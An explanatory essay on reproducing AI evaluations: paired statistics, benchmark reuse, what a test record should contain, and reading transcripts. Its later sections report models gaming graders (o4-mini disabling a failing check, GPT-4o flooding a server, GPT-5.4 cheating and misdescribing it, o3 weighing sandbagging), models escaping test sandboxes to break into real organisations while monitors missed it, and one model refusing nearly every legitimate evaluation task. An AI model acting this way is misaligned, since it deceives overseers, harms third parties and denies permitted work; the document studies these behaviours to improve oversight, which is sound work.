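The outsider's score of 42% is 8 points above the developer's. The wrong formula gives a 9-point margin, so the gap looks like luck. Under the right formula, luck would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand, so something about the two runs was probably different. If the outsider had instead rebuilt the test with 200 new tasks, the 9-point margin would be the right one, and a score of 42% would not be very surprising.

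The outsider does not know in advance which tasks the model solves half the time, and the totals of 68 and 84 do not reveal it. Fortunately, it is enough to compare the two runs task by task and count the tasks on which they disagree. If there are *d* of them, and the runs differ only by luck, Miller's formula for paired results reduces to roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

Here are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

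| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 62 | 36 |
| Solved only in the outsider's run | 22 | 48 |
| Solved only in the developer's run | 6 | 32 |
| Solved in neither | 110 | 84 |
| Tasks on which the runs disagree | 28 | 80 |
| Largest gap to expect from luck (95%) | 5.2 points | 8.8 points |

The 8-point gap is a real discrepancy in the left-hand column but could be chance in the right-hand one. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell which column applies. The developer could settle this by publishing the 200 pass/fail results as ones and zeros, in about three lines of a system card. In the left-hand case, the outsider would also have a list of 22 tasks to investigate, and might find, for example, that most of them need a tool that kept timing out in the developer's harness.

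These formulas also show that the developer's limit is ambiguous, since it could refer to these 200 tasks or to tasks of this kind in general. If the model behaves as described, its chance of reaching 40% on a re-run of the same 200 tasks is about one in a thousand, so the developer can be confident that the model is below the limit on those tasks. But if the limit refers to tasks of this kind, which is surely what anyone worried about hackers cares about, the interval of 27% to 41% applies, and the model could still be above the limit. Repeating the test helps only a little. Four runs that averaged 34% would narrow the interval to about 28% to 40%, and no number of runs on the same tasks would make it much narrower, so the developer would need more tasks.

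Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, to remove luck from the results. Doing so changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure, and it can turn tasks that the model solves half the time into tasks that it always or never solves. Repeated runs would then agree more closely, but the score would be no better a guide to how the model does on other tasks.

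When tasks are related, the simple formula can understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the formula's, because answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. If the invented developer had made its 200 computers from 40 templates, five from each, and the model always solved all five or none, the test would have only 40 independent results, and the interval would run from about 19% to 49%.

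Mistakes of this sort seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and outsiders could copy this precaution. An outsider who runs the 200 tasks twice on the same model and gets 42% and 33% should find out why the results differ before accusing the developer of anything.

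### Reuse in practice

When the difference between two models is large, a reused test can reveal it with little statistical analysis. SecureBio has a benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests to help evade biological screening. Earlier models had refused some of these requests even when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes running the benchmark on an early variant of the new model with those filters off. The variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November. The variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection. SecureBio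 could recognise the early variant's behaviour as a step backwards because it had results from earlier models to compare.

Reusing a test is less informative when most models pass or fail the same tasks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. A developer can replace such tasks and still compare new models with older ones by running an older model on the new version. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

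*TASTE*, a test of judgement about AI safety research, is a harder case for reuse. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and Baig and colleagues put human researchers at 77%.

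The figure for human agreement is an estimate, and other people can use the stored scores to calculate it differently. One proposal appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. When they chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. A more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the humans had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the test's creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

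To re-run TASTE, an outsider would need details that few people would think to ask for, such as how refusals were handled. When Fable 5 refused a question, Baig and colleagues used its answer to the same question with the proposals in the opposite order. If that wasn't available, they used its answer at a lower effort setting, and as a last resort an answer from a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The outsider would also need the exact prompt, because its wording changed which model scored higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own opinion, while Fable 5 scored 60% both times.

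The paper gives the prompts, the effort settings and the rule for refusals, and AI safety researchers can request the test itself through a form. Some test makers share much less. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test of how efficiently models design experiments, but withholds all eight tasks to keep them out of training data. Outsiders would have to rebuild the test with their own tasks and human experts.

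With only 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, and Baig and colleagues give margins of about 10 points either way. If 19 models all guessed, the best score would average just under 60%. The 19 actual scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. So the totals alone give little reason to think any model can do the task, or that Fable 5 is better than the rest.

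Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions. By a simple calculation, a guesser would do that well about once in a thousand tries, but the real odds are less extreme because many pairs share a proposal and Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If the 69% and the 60% come from the same run, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. That is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which the researchers were told not to focus on. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, but that is only about three pairs.

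Suppose a newer model scores 38% on TASTE. A model that merely lacked judgement would get about half the pairs right by guessing, so a score reliably below that would mean the model was responding to something the researchers disliked, such as a proposal that sticks closely to its question. The score could also be luck, since about one in twenty models that guess should land outside the 10-point margin. Pair-by-pair answers would show whether the newer model's errors are concentrated in the same 18 pairs as Fable 5's. Running the model on TASTE ten more times would not settle which explanation is right, because every run would use the same 92 pairs. Somebody would have to rebuild the test with new judgements from other researchers.

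## What a record must contain for a stranger to repeat the test

Suppose a law required the invented developer to record its 200-task test in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate" it. Like "reproducible", the phrase is vague about who the third party is, what they should be able to do with the record, and how close their result should come to the original.

*AS 1215* is the documentation standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Since 2004, it has required an audit file to contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. "Experienced" means the reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file need not explain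 either. Auditors can't fill a gap in the file with an oral explanation alone, although they may use one to clarify other written evidence.

AS 1215 requires only that the reader can follow the work. An auditor who checked every 40th invoice, starting with number 452, can write that down, and anyone who doubts the result can pull the same invoices. Because a model gives new answers each time, an AI test needs a stricter rule. An experienced evaluator who has never worked with the developer should be able to set up the test from the file alone, run it on the same snapshot, and get a score that differs from the original by no more than chance would explain, which is about 5 points for the 200 tasks. The evaluator should also be able to follow the developer's reasoning from the score to the decision.

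A developer can test the file before release by giving it to someone from another team and noting every question they ask, since each one points to something missing. An outsider would probably have more questions, because a colleague knows the company's habits. Vishwarupe and colleagues set a similar standard for claims that are safe to document in public. They want the prompts, code, scoring rules, data and version identifiers, with instructions good enough to rerun the test behind each claim.

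### Tasks, model and instructions

The tasks themselves change because people find mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. If a test's maintainers repair or drop such tasks, its difficulty changes even though its name may stay the same. If 30 of the invented developer's 200 computers turned out to be impossible to break into, dropping them would raise the score for the same 68 successes to 40%.

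The record needs to list the tasks and give the version of the test suite. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends version numbers that distinguish a redesign from a bug fix. It also recommends recording the *commit hash*, a code that identifies the exact state of the software.

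The record must also state the answer format, because it can change the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59%. When SecureBio later required the models to pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI did state which format it had used. Readers can therefore see why one comparison shows no progress and the other shows a good deal.

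A snapshot's label may not be enough to identify the model. Companies can offer the same model with different limits on text length, or at reduced numerical precision, which saves memory but can make the model less capable. The International Network advises evaluators to record which company ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. Before starting, they should also compare their results on a few tasks with published scores.

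Testers usually try several prompts, and the record should include the ones they dropped. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the 200 tasks will end up with a prompt that suits those tasks and a score that overstates how well the model would do on others. The International Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the prompt and the rest for the final score.

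That split would work badly for the invented developer, because with only 50 tasks left for the final score, the margin of error around 34% would grow from about 7 points either way to about 13. The International Network adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages, so the developer would do better to write 20 extra tasks and use those to adjust the prompt.

Tools can make a much larger difference. Cursor, which sells AI programming software, examined how models had solved the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed off the projects' change histories, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

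Opus's score fell less than the 63% might suggest. If it had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it looked up the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%, so it evidently could solve most of them without looking. Even so, if a record lists "command line" under tools and doesn't mention the internet, a stranger could get a score 14 or 21 points away from the original and not know why.

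### Attempts, luck and hardware

If a model gets several attempts at each task, the record has to give the rule for combining them. In the earlier example, the model always solves 40 of the 200 tasks, never solves 104, and solves the other 56 half the time. With ten attempts per task, its score would be about 48% if one success is enough, 34% if the developer averages the attempts, and 20% if all ten must succeed. Counting a single success makes sense in a test of dangerous abilities, because a hacker can keep trying, but a customer who wants dependable work would care more about the score that requires all ten to succeed.

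The record should also include the computing budget and the number of runs that used it up. A model that was still working when the budget ran out might have succeeded with more, while one that stopped after a tenth of its budget would probably have failed anyway.

Developers also need to report how many times they ran the whole test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. In the 200-task example, a developer that ran the test five times and reported the best result would gain about 2 points on average.

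Even if the record gives the temperature as 0, a stranger who repeats the test should not expect identical answers. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. According to the International Network, one cause is the way providers process requests in batches, which can change a model's output even when the tester changes nothing.

When a model works on a computer, the computer's limits also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. The test specifies memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any run that exceeded these amounts, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

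Anthropic then tried six settings, from the strict ceiling to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict ceiling. As the limit rose to three times the specified resources, the share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, technical failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 because the extra resources helped the model solve tasks.

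On one statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the run fails during installation, before the model has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed under the tight limit. The two limits therefore reward different ways of working, and it isn't obvious that either is right for a test of hacking ability.

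How much extra memory raises scores depends on the test. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the usual amount raised the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models, though the trend seems to hold for them. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and the level at which the system kills it, because "4 GB of memory" could mean either. Its staff also noticed that scores drift with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. They have not measured this, but recording when each run took place is easy.

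### Graders, human scores and missing runs

If the grader is a short program, the record can include the program itself. If the grader is another AI model, the stranger needs to know which model it was, what instructions it had, and how often its grades matched people's. If that model wrongly passed one in twenty of the invented developer's 132 failures, it would add six or seven successes and raise the success rate by about 3 points. The International Network advises evaluators to compare such graders with human judgement on a representative sample and to keep the graders' logs.

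Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a result is worrying. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

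On the virology test, however, Reed and colleagues note that the experts took the harder version, in which they had to find all the correct answers, while Gemini took the easier one. The comparison still makes the risk easier to judge than a chart of Gemini models would, but it shows that a record must give the same details for a human score as for a model's: who took the test, how long they had, what they could look up, and which version they answered.

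Missing runs can also change a score. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 points depending on how the models would have done on the other 23, though the real range is probably narrower, since a model is unlikely to fail or solve all of them. But problems that are hard to run may also be unusually hard to solve, and an outsider could check this with a list of the missing ones.

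Some deviations from the plan affect every run. Suppose the invented developer discovered after its test that a set-up error had given the model more access to the 200 computers than intended. If the record described the error, another evaluator could repeat the test with it, to check the developer's result, or without it, to see how much the extra access had helped. If the developer instead fixed the error without recording it, and next year's model did worse, people might conclude that the newer model was weaker.

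### From the score to the decision

A record must include the reasons for a decision, because rerunning the test can't recover them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that covers these reasons in some detail. Under this standard, developers should state which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed.

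One of their examples shows why a single cutoff isn't enough. Science undergraduates score 60% on an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Choosing an answer from a list is easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence of it. In the invented developer's test, by contrast, the 200 computers may be harder to break into than a typical hospital's network, so a model that fails on most of them could still be dangerous. The record should therefore explain how the tasks compare with real targets, as well as where the 40% came from.

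AS 1215 is stricter about inconvenient evidence, requiring auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Auditors have 14 days after releasing the audit report to assemble the file, and must keep it for seven years. After the 14-day deadline, they may not delete anything, but they may add material if they record the date, who added it and why. An AI developer could adopt these rules without any new technology. The rule against deletion would be particularly useful, because someone who learns of an accident a year later may be tempted to delete unfavorable notes.

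### What published reports leave out

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report, even partly. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

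The reports also varied from test to test. OpenAI's report met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for a test on biological risk. Google DeepMind's report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, but it included margins of error for the virology test, which the other two reports left out. Each company could therefore have improved its report by copying its competitors.

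Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM, and they were grading reports that came out before the standard existed. But two of the three graded most tests independently, and they invited the companies to object. They also chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was, though they can't show how good the reports are now. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure only reporting, so a developer can get a perfect score for an honest description of a bad test.

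In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined far more results in much less depth. Their system gathers published scores and settings from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, test and measure came with the most basic settings for a rerun: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests where the model acts as an agent. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For agent tests, which would include the invented developer's, the plan and the limits were always missing.

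In the 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same test, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers' entries contained none. The missing settings matter because results often disagree. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and scores in 94 of those groups differed by more than Ghosh and colleagues' 5% threshold.

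The 96.5% figure may overstate how much developers leave out, since a setting that appears only deep in a system card might never reach the database. But the check is also lenient. For instance, it doesn't cover hardware, so a result could pass and still differ by 6 points from what a stranger would get.

The US government's guidance, AI 800-2, is still a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to consider reporting the result for each task as well as the total, and asks NIST to include how much each result varies between runs. Of two models with the same average, one might always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other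 fails unpredictably.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a broader NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for describing models and datasets but excludes the filters and other components around a model. A developer that relies on those filters to make a release safe would have to document them separately.

None of these documents alone would be enough for the invented developer. The International Network covers settings and discarded prompts thoroughly, but leaves out the interpretation of results and, formally, tests of agents. It also mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible evaluations. STREAM covers the reasoning, but its checklist does not mention hardware. AS 1215, an auditing standard, covers dissent and deletion but not temperature settings.

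### A record for the 200-task test

A usable record can combine them, and most of the entries are short. The names, dates and extra results in this one are invented, as is the developer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model needs no extra safeguards against misuse by hackers |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks in version 1.2.0 of the suite; the file includes the tasks, code and commit hash |
| Relation to real targets | Two security consultants judged the computers similar to a small firm's network and easier to attack than a hospital's |
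| Model | Snapshot 0312 on the developer's own servers, with production filters off. Customers will get snapshot 0319, which solved 14 of 40 randomly chosen tasks (35%) |
| Prompt | Full text in the file. The team tried six prompts on 20 other tasks and kept the best; the file includes all six, with scores |
| Tools | Command line, no internet access |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt per task, with up to 500,000 tokens or two hours. Of the 132 failed runs, 31 ran out of tokens |
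| Sampling | Temperature 1, highest reasoning setting |
| Hardware | Two processors and 4 GB of memory guaranteed; the system kills a run that exceeds 4 GB |
| Grader | A program that looks for an exact match with the secret string. Two people read 30 failed transcripts and found no correct answer among them |
| Human baseline | Four security professionals tried ten tasks each, with two hours per task and no internet access, and solved 22 of 40 (55%) |
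| Result | 68 of 200 (34%), 95% interval 27% to 41%, from one run of the test on 13 March; the file lists a pass or fail for every task |
| Excluded and repeated runs | The team excluded no tasks and repeated nine |
| Deviations from plan | Those nine runs had exceeded 4 GB. The team repeated them on 15 March with a limit of 12 GB, and three succeeded. Without the repeats, the score is 65 of 200 (32.5%) |
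| Limit | 40%, which the head of security set on 1 March, before the test, to stay well below the professionals' 55% |
| Decision | The chief executive approved release without extra safeguards on 21 March, after the head of security had reviewed the results for three days |
| Disagreement | One tester wanted 200 more tasks because the interval includes 40%. The head of security replied that the limit applied to these 200 tasks |

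With this record and the files, a stranger could repeat the test and see weaknesses in the decision that are not apparent from the score of 34%. The two consultants thought a hospital would be harder to attack than the test computers, which is mildly reassuring but weak evidence. The 31 runs that ran out of tokens are more troubling. If the model had solved 12 of those tasks with a larger token budget, it would have reached the limit of 40%, so a stranger with little money should start by running those 31 again.

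## Full transcripts and what re-reading them finds

In the invented developer's record, two people read 30 of the 132 failed transcripts and found no correct answer that the grader had missed. Nobody read the 68 successful ones. If the model came across some of the secret strings without breaking into anything, those runs count as successes, because the grader checks only whether the string matches. The score of 34% would then be correct by the test's rule but overstate what the model can do.

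### Correct scores that mislead

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test transcripts in 2025 and found three runs in which GPT-5 had solved a hacking puzzle by finding the solution online, and one in which o3 had done the same. The puzzles came from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions.

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In another of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was responding. In five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini's code passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one case, it switched off the check that was failing.

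Refusals, by contrast, lower scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each been given 71 hacking tasks ten times. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI called B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The grader had marked all these runs as failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

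Sometimes a model fails a task because the test environment is broken. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it set off a security alert, but a pass/fail table would have shown only an ordinary failure.

For a release decision, errors that lower a model's score are usually more dangerous than errors that raise it. A score that is too low can lead a developer to leave out safeguards the model needs, while a model that looked up its answers may only get unnecessary safeguards.

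### The case for log analysis

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine what a model received, did and produced in a test, not only whether it passed. People who rely on a score usually infer that the model has the ability being tested, will be as useful in real work as the score suggests, and will do that work safely. The paper collects cases in which each inference was wrong.

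| Inference from the score | What closer reading found |
|---|---|
| The model has, or lacks, the ability | Installing missing software raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. Overly strict numerical limits understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, by 17% |
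| The model will be useful in real work | Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench |
| The model will work safely | Web agents broke the stated policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed. Some customer-service agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount |

Some of these cases didn't need a full transcript. The maintainers, for example, could judge the submitted code without knowing how the model wrote it. But in one run, o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. Its final answer was the same as if it had never considered this, so only the transcript could show that it had.

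The paper's main study concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a policy document and look things up in a database. Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models and measured the share of the 50 tasks that each would solve five times out of five. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must therefore have averaged 1.6% on the faulty half.

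The search was bound to push scores up because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every model failed and used AI readers to look for faults only in failed runs. They would have missed any fault that let a model pass undeservedly. The faults they found seem real, though, because a team at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the 25 tasks.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the rules under this pressure about four times as often. An airline that compared only the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

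Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that better tests would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. Another objection they answer is that a success counts however the model achieved it. That is fair if the question is whether the model can get the secret string. But a test is supposed to predict what the model will do elsewhere, and a model that found the string in a competitor's blog post won't find a hospital's password that way.

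The strongest objection is that somebody has to read the transcripts, and if the reader is another AI model, its judgement needs checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that additional transcript reading costs less than additional test runs. The first point is plausible for a behaviour such as refusal, but their own results, given below, suggest that it is less true when the reader has to decide whether a task was fair.

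They say evaluators skip log analysis because doing it well takes time and money, and hardly anyone holds evaluators to account for leaving it out. They want a public list of each test's known faults, and they want developers to release the logs of their pre-release tests by default, with controlled access for sensitive material.

There is some evidence that releasing transcripts helps evaluators find problems. According to CAISI, the public SWE-bench leaderboard keeps transcripts of submitted runs. When people discovered that models could find the fixes for some tasks in a project's change history, outsiders could use the transcripts to check how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the test without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. The test's documentation had not made clear which was right.

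### How to read 6,390 transcripts

Many of the transcripts in AISI's study ran to more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or two years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore read some transcripts themselves, search the rest by computer, and use AI models to look for things that a simple search would miss.

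Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend starting by reading transcripts by hand, some chosen at random and others because they look odd. A success after very few steps may mean that the model found a shortcut, and a run that hit its limit may be a sign of a broken tool. Cases where a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones are also worth checking.

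AISI measured the extent of B4's refusals by plotting the length of every transcript. It also found that B4 had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to refuse. Searching for particular words is less reliable than these simple counts. Dubois and colleagues searched a set of hacking transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals worded differently.

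They then gave an AI model a written definition of refusal and had it read whole transcripts. It gave each one of four labels, from no refusal to complete refusal, and matched the researchers' own labels on 99% of 400 samples. But while going through the results, the researchers noticed that some of the tested models gave up by declaring the task unsolvable, and they had to widen the definition to include this. Close agreement with people shows that an AI reader applies the definition correctly, but the reader can still miss refusals that the definition leaves out.

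Deciding whether a test task is faulty takes more judgement. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues compared two AI readers and the Amazon team with their own manual check:

| Reader | Tasks flagged, of 50 | Agreed with the manual check | False alarms | Missed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The AI readers missed few faults but raised many false alarms. This works well as long as people check every flag before it goes into a report. The manual check isn't a perfect standard either, since two groups of people disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

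Dubois and colleagues note that AI readers sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report something that isn't there. They can also overlook details in the middle of a long text and may favour answers from models similar to themselves. Asking the reader to cite the lines it relies on makes false claims easier to catch. CAISI compares verdicts from several AI readers and found that the readers became much more reliable when given the intended solution. Evaluators also have to repeat the checks whenever they switch readers, because another model may interpret the same instructions differently.

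When AISI asked tested models whether they had cheated, the models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention cheating either. Anyone looking for cheating therefore has to check the commands a model ran and their output, as well as the model's own account.

### The search for runs that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left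 them connected, and in six runs they got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

Stored transcripts made this possible, since the runs were long over and no victim had complained. The transcripts were already months old, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

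The AI-assisted search in July also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

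A closer look also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it mainly blamed the set-up, because the models kept describing the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored good evidence that the systems were real and had behaved recklessly. This conclusion rested partly on restarting a model from a chosen point in a stored transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real network were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. An outsider with the transcript but no access to the model could not have run that experiment.

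Anthropic also tested new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Network monitoring can also reveal such incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July. The subsequent investigation found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Monitoring can allow staff to stop a run in progress, while transcripts help them establish afterwards what the model did and how often. METR (2026) also scanned its own tests and reported no evidence so far that any agent had hacked a third party.

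### What five transcripts can show

Suppose the invented developer offers an outsider five transcripts chosen at random, a number that also appears in the EU's rules. If a fault affects a share *f* of all runs, the chance that at least one of *k* random transcripts shows it is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

If a fault appears in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one of five transcripts shows it is $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$, so the outsider would miss it about three times in four. The formula assumes a very large set of runs and a reader who recognises the fault on sight. The table applies it to some real rates, including the 14.1% of runs in which GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in AISI's tests, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

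| Fault | Share of runs | Chance of seeing it in 5 | Chance in 50 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4's refusals | 30% | 83% | Over 99% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat | 14.1% | 53% | Over 99% | 20 |
| Hypothetical fault | 5% | 23% | 92% | 59 |
| o4-mini's false fixes | About 1% | 5% | 39% | 299 |

Five clean transcripts are weak reassurance. A fault that affected 45% of runs would still be absent from a sample of five about one time in twenty. That figure assumes the transcripts were chosen at random, so it doesn't apply if the developer picks them itself.

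A small random sample will probably miss rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review had reached real organisations, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

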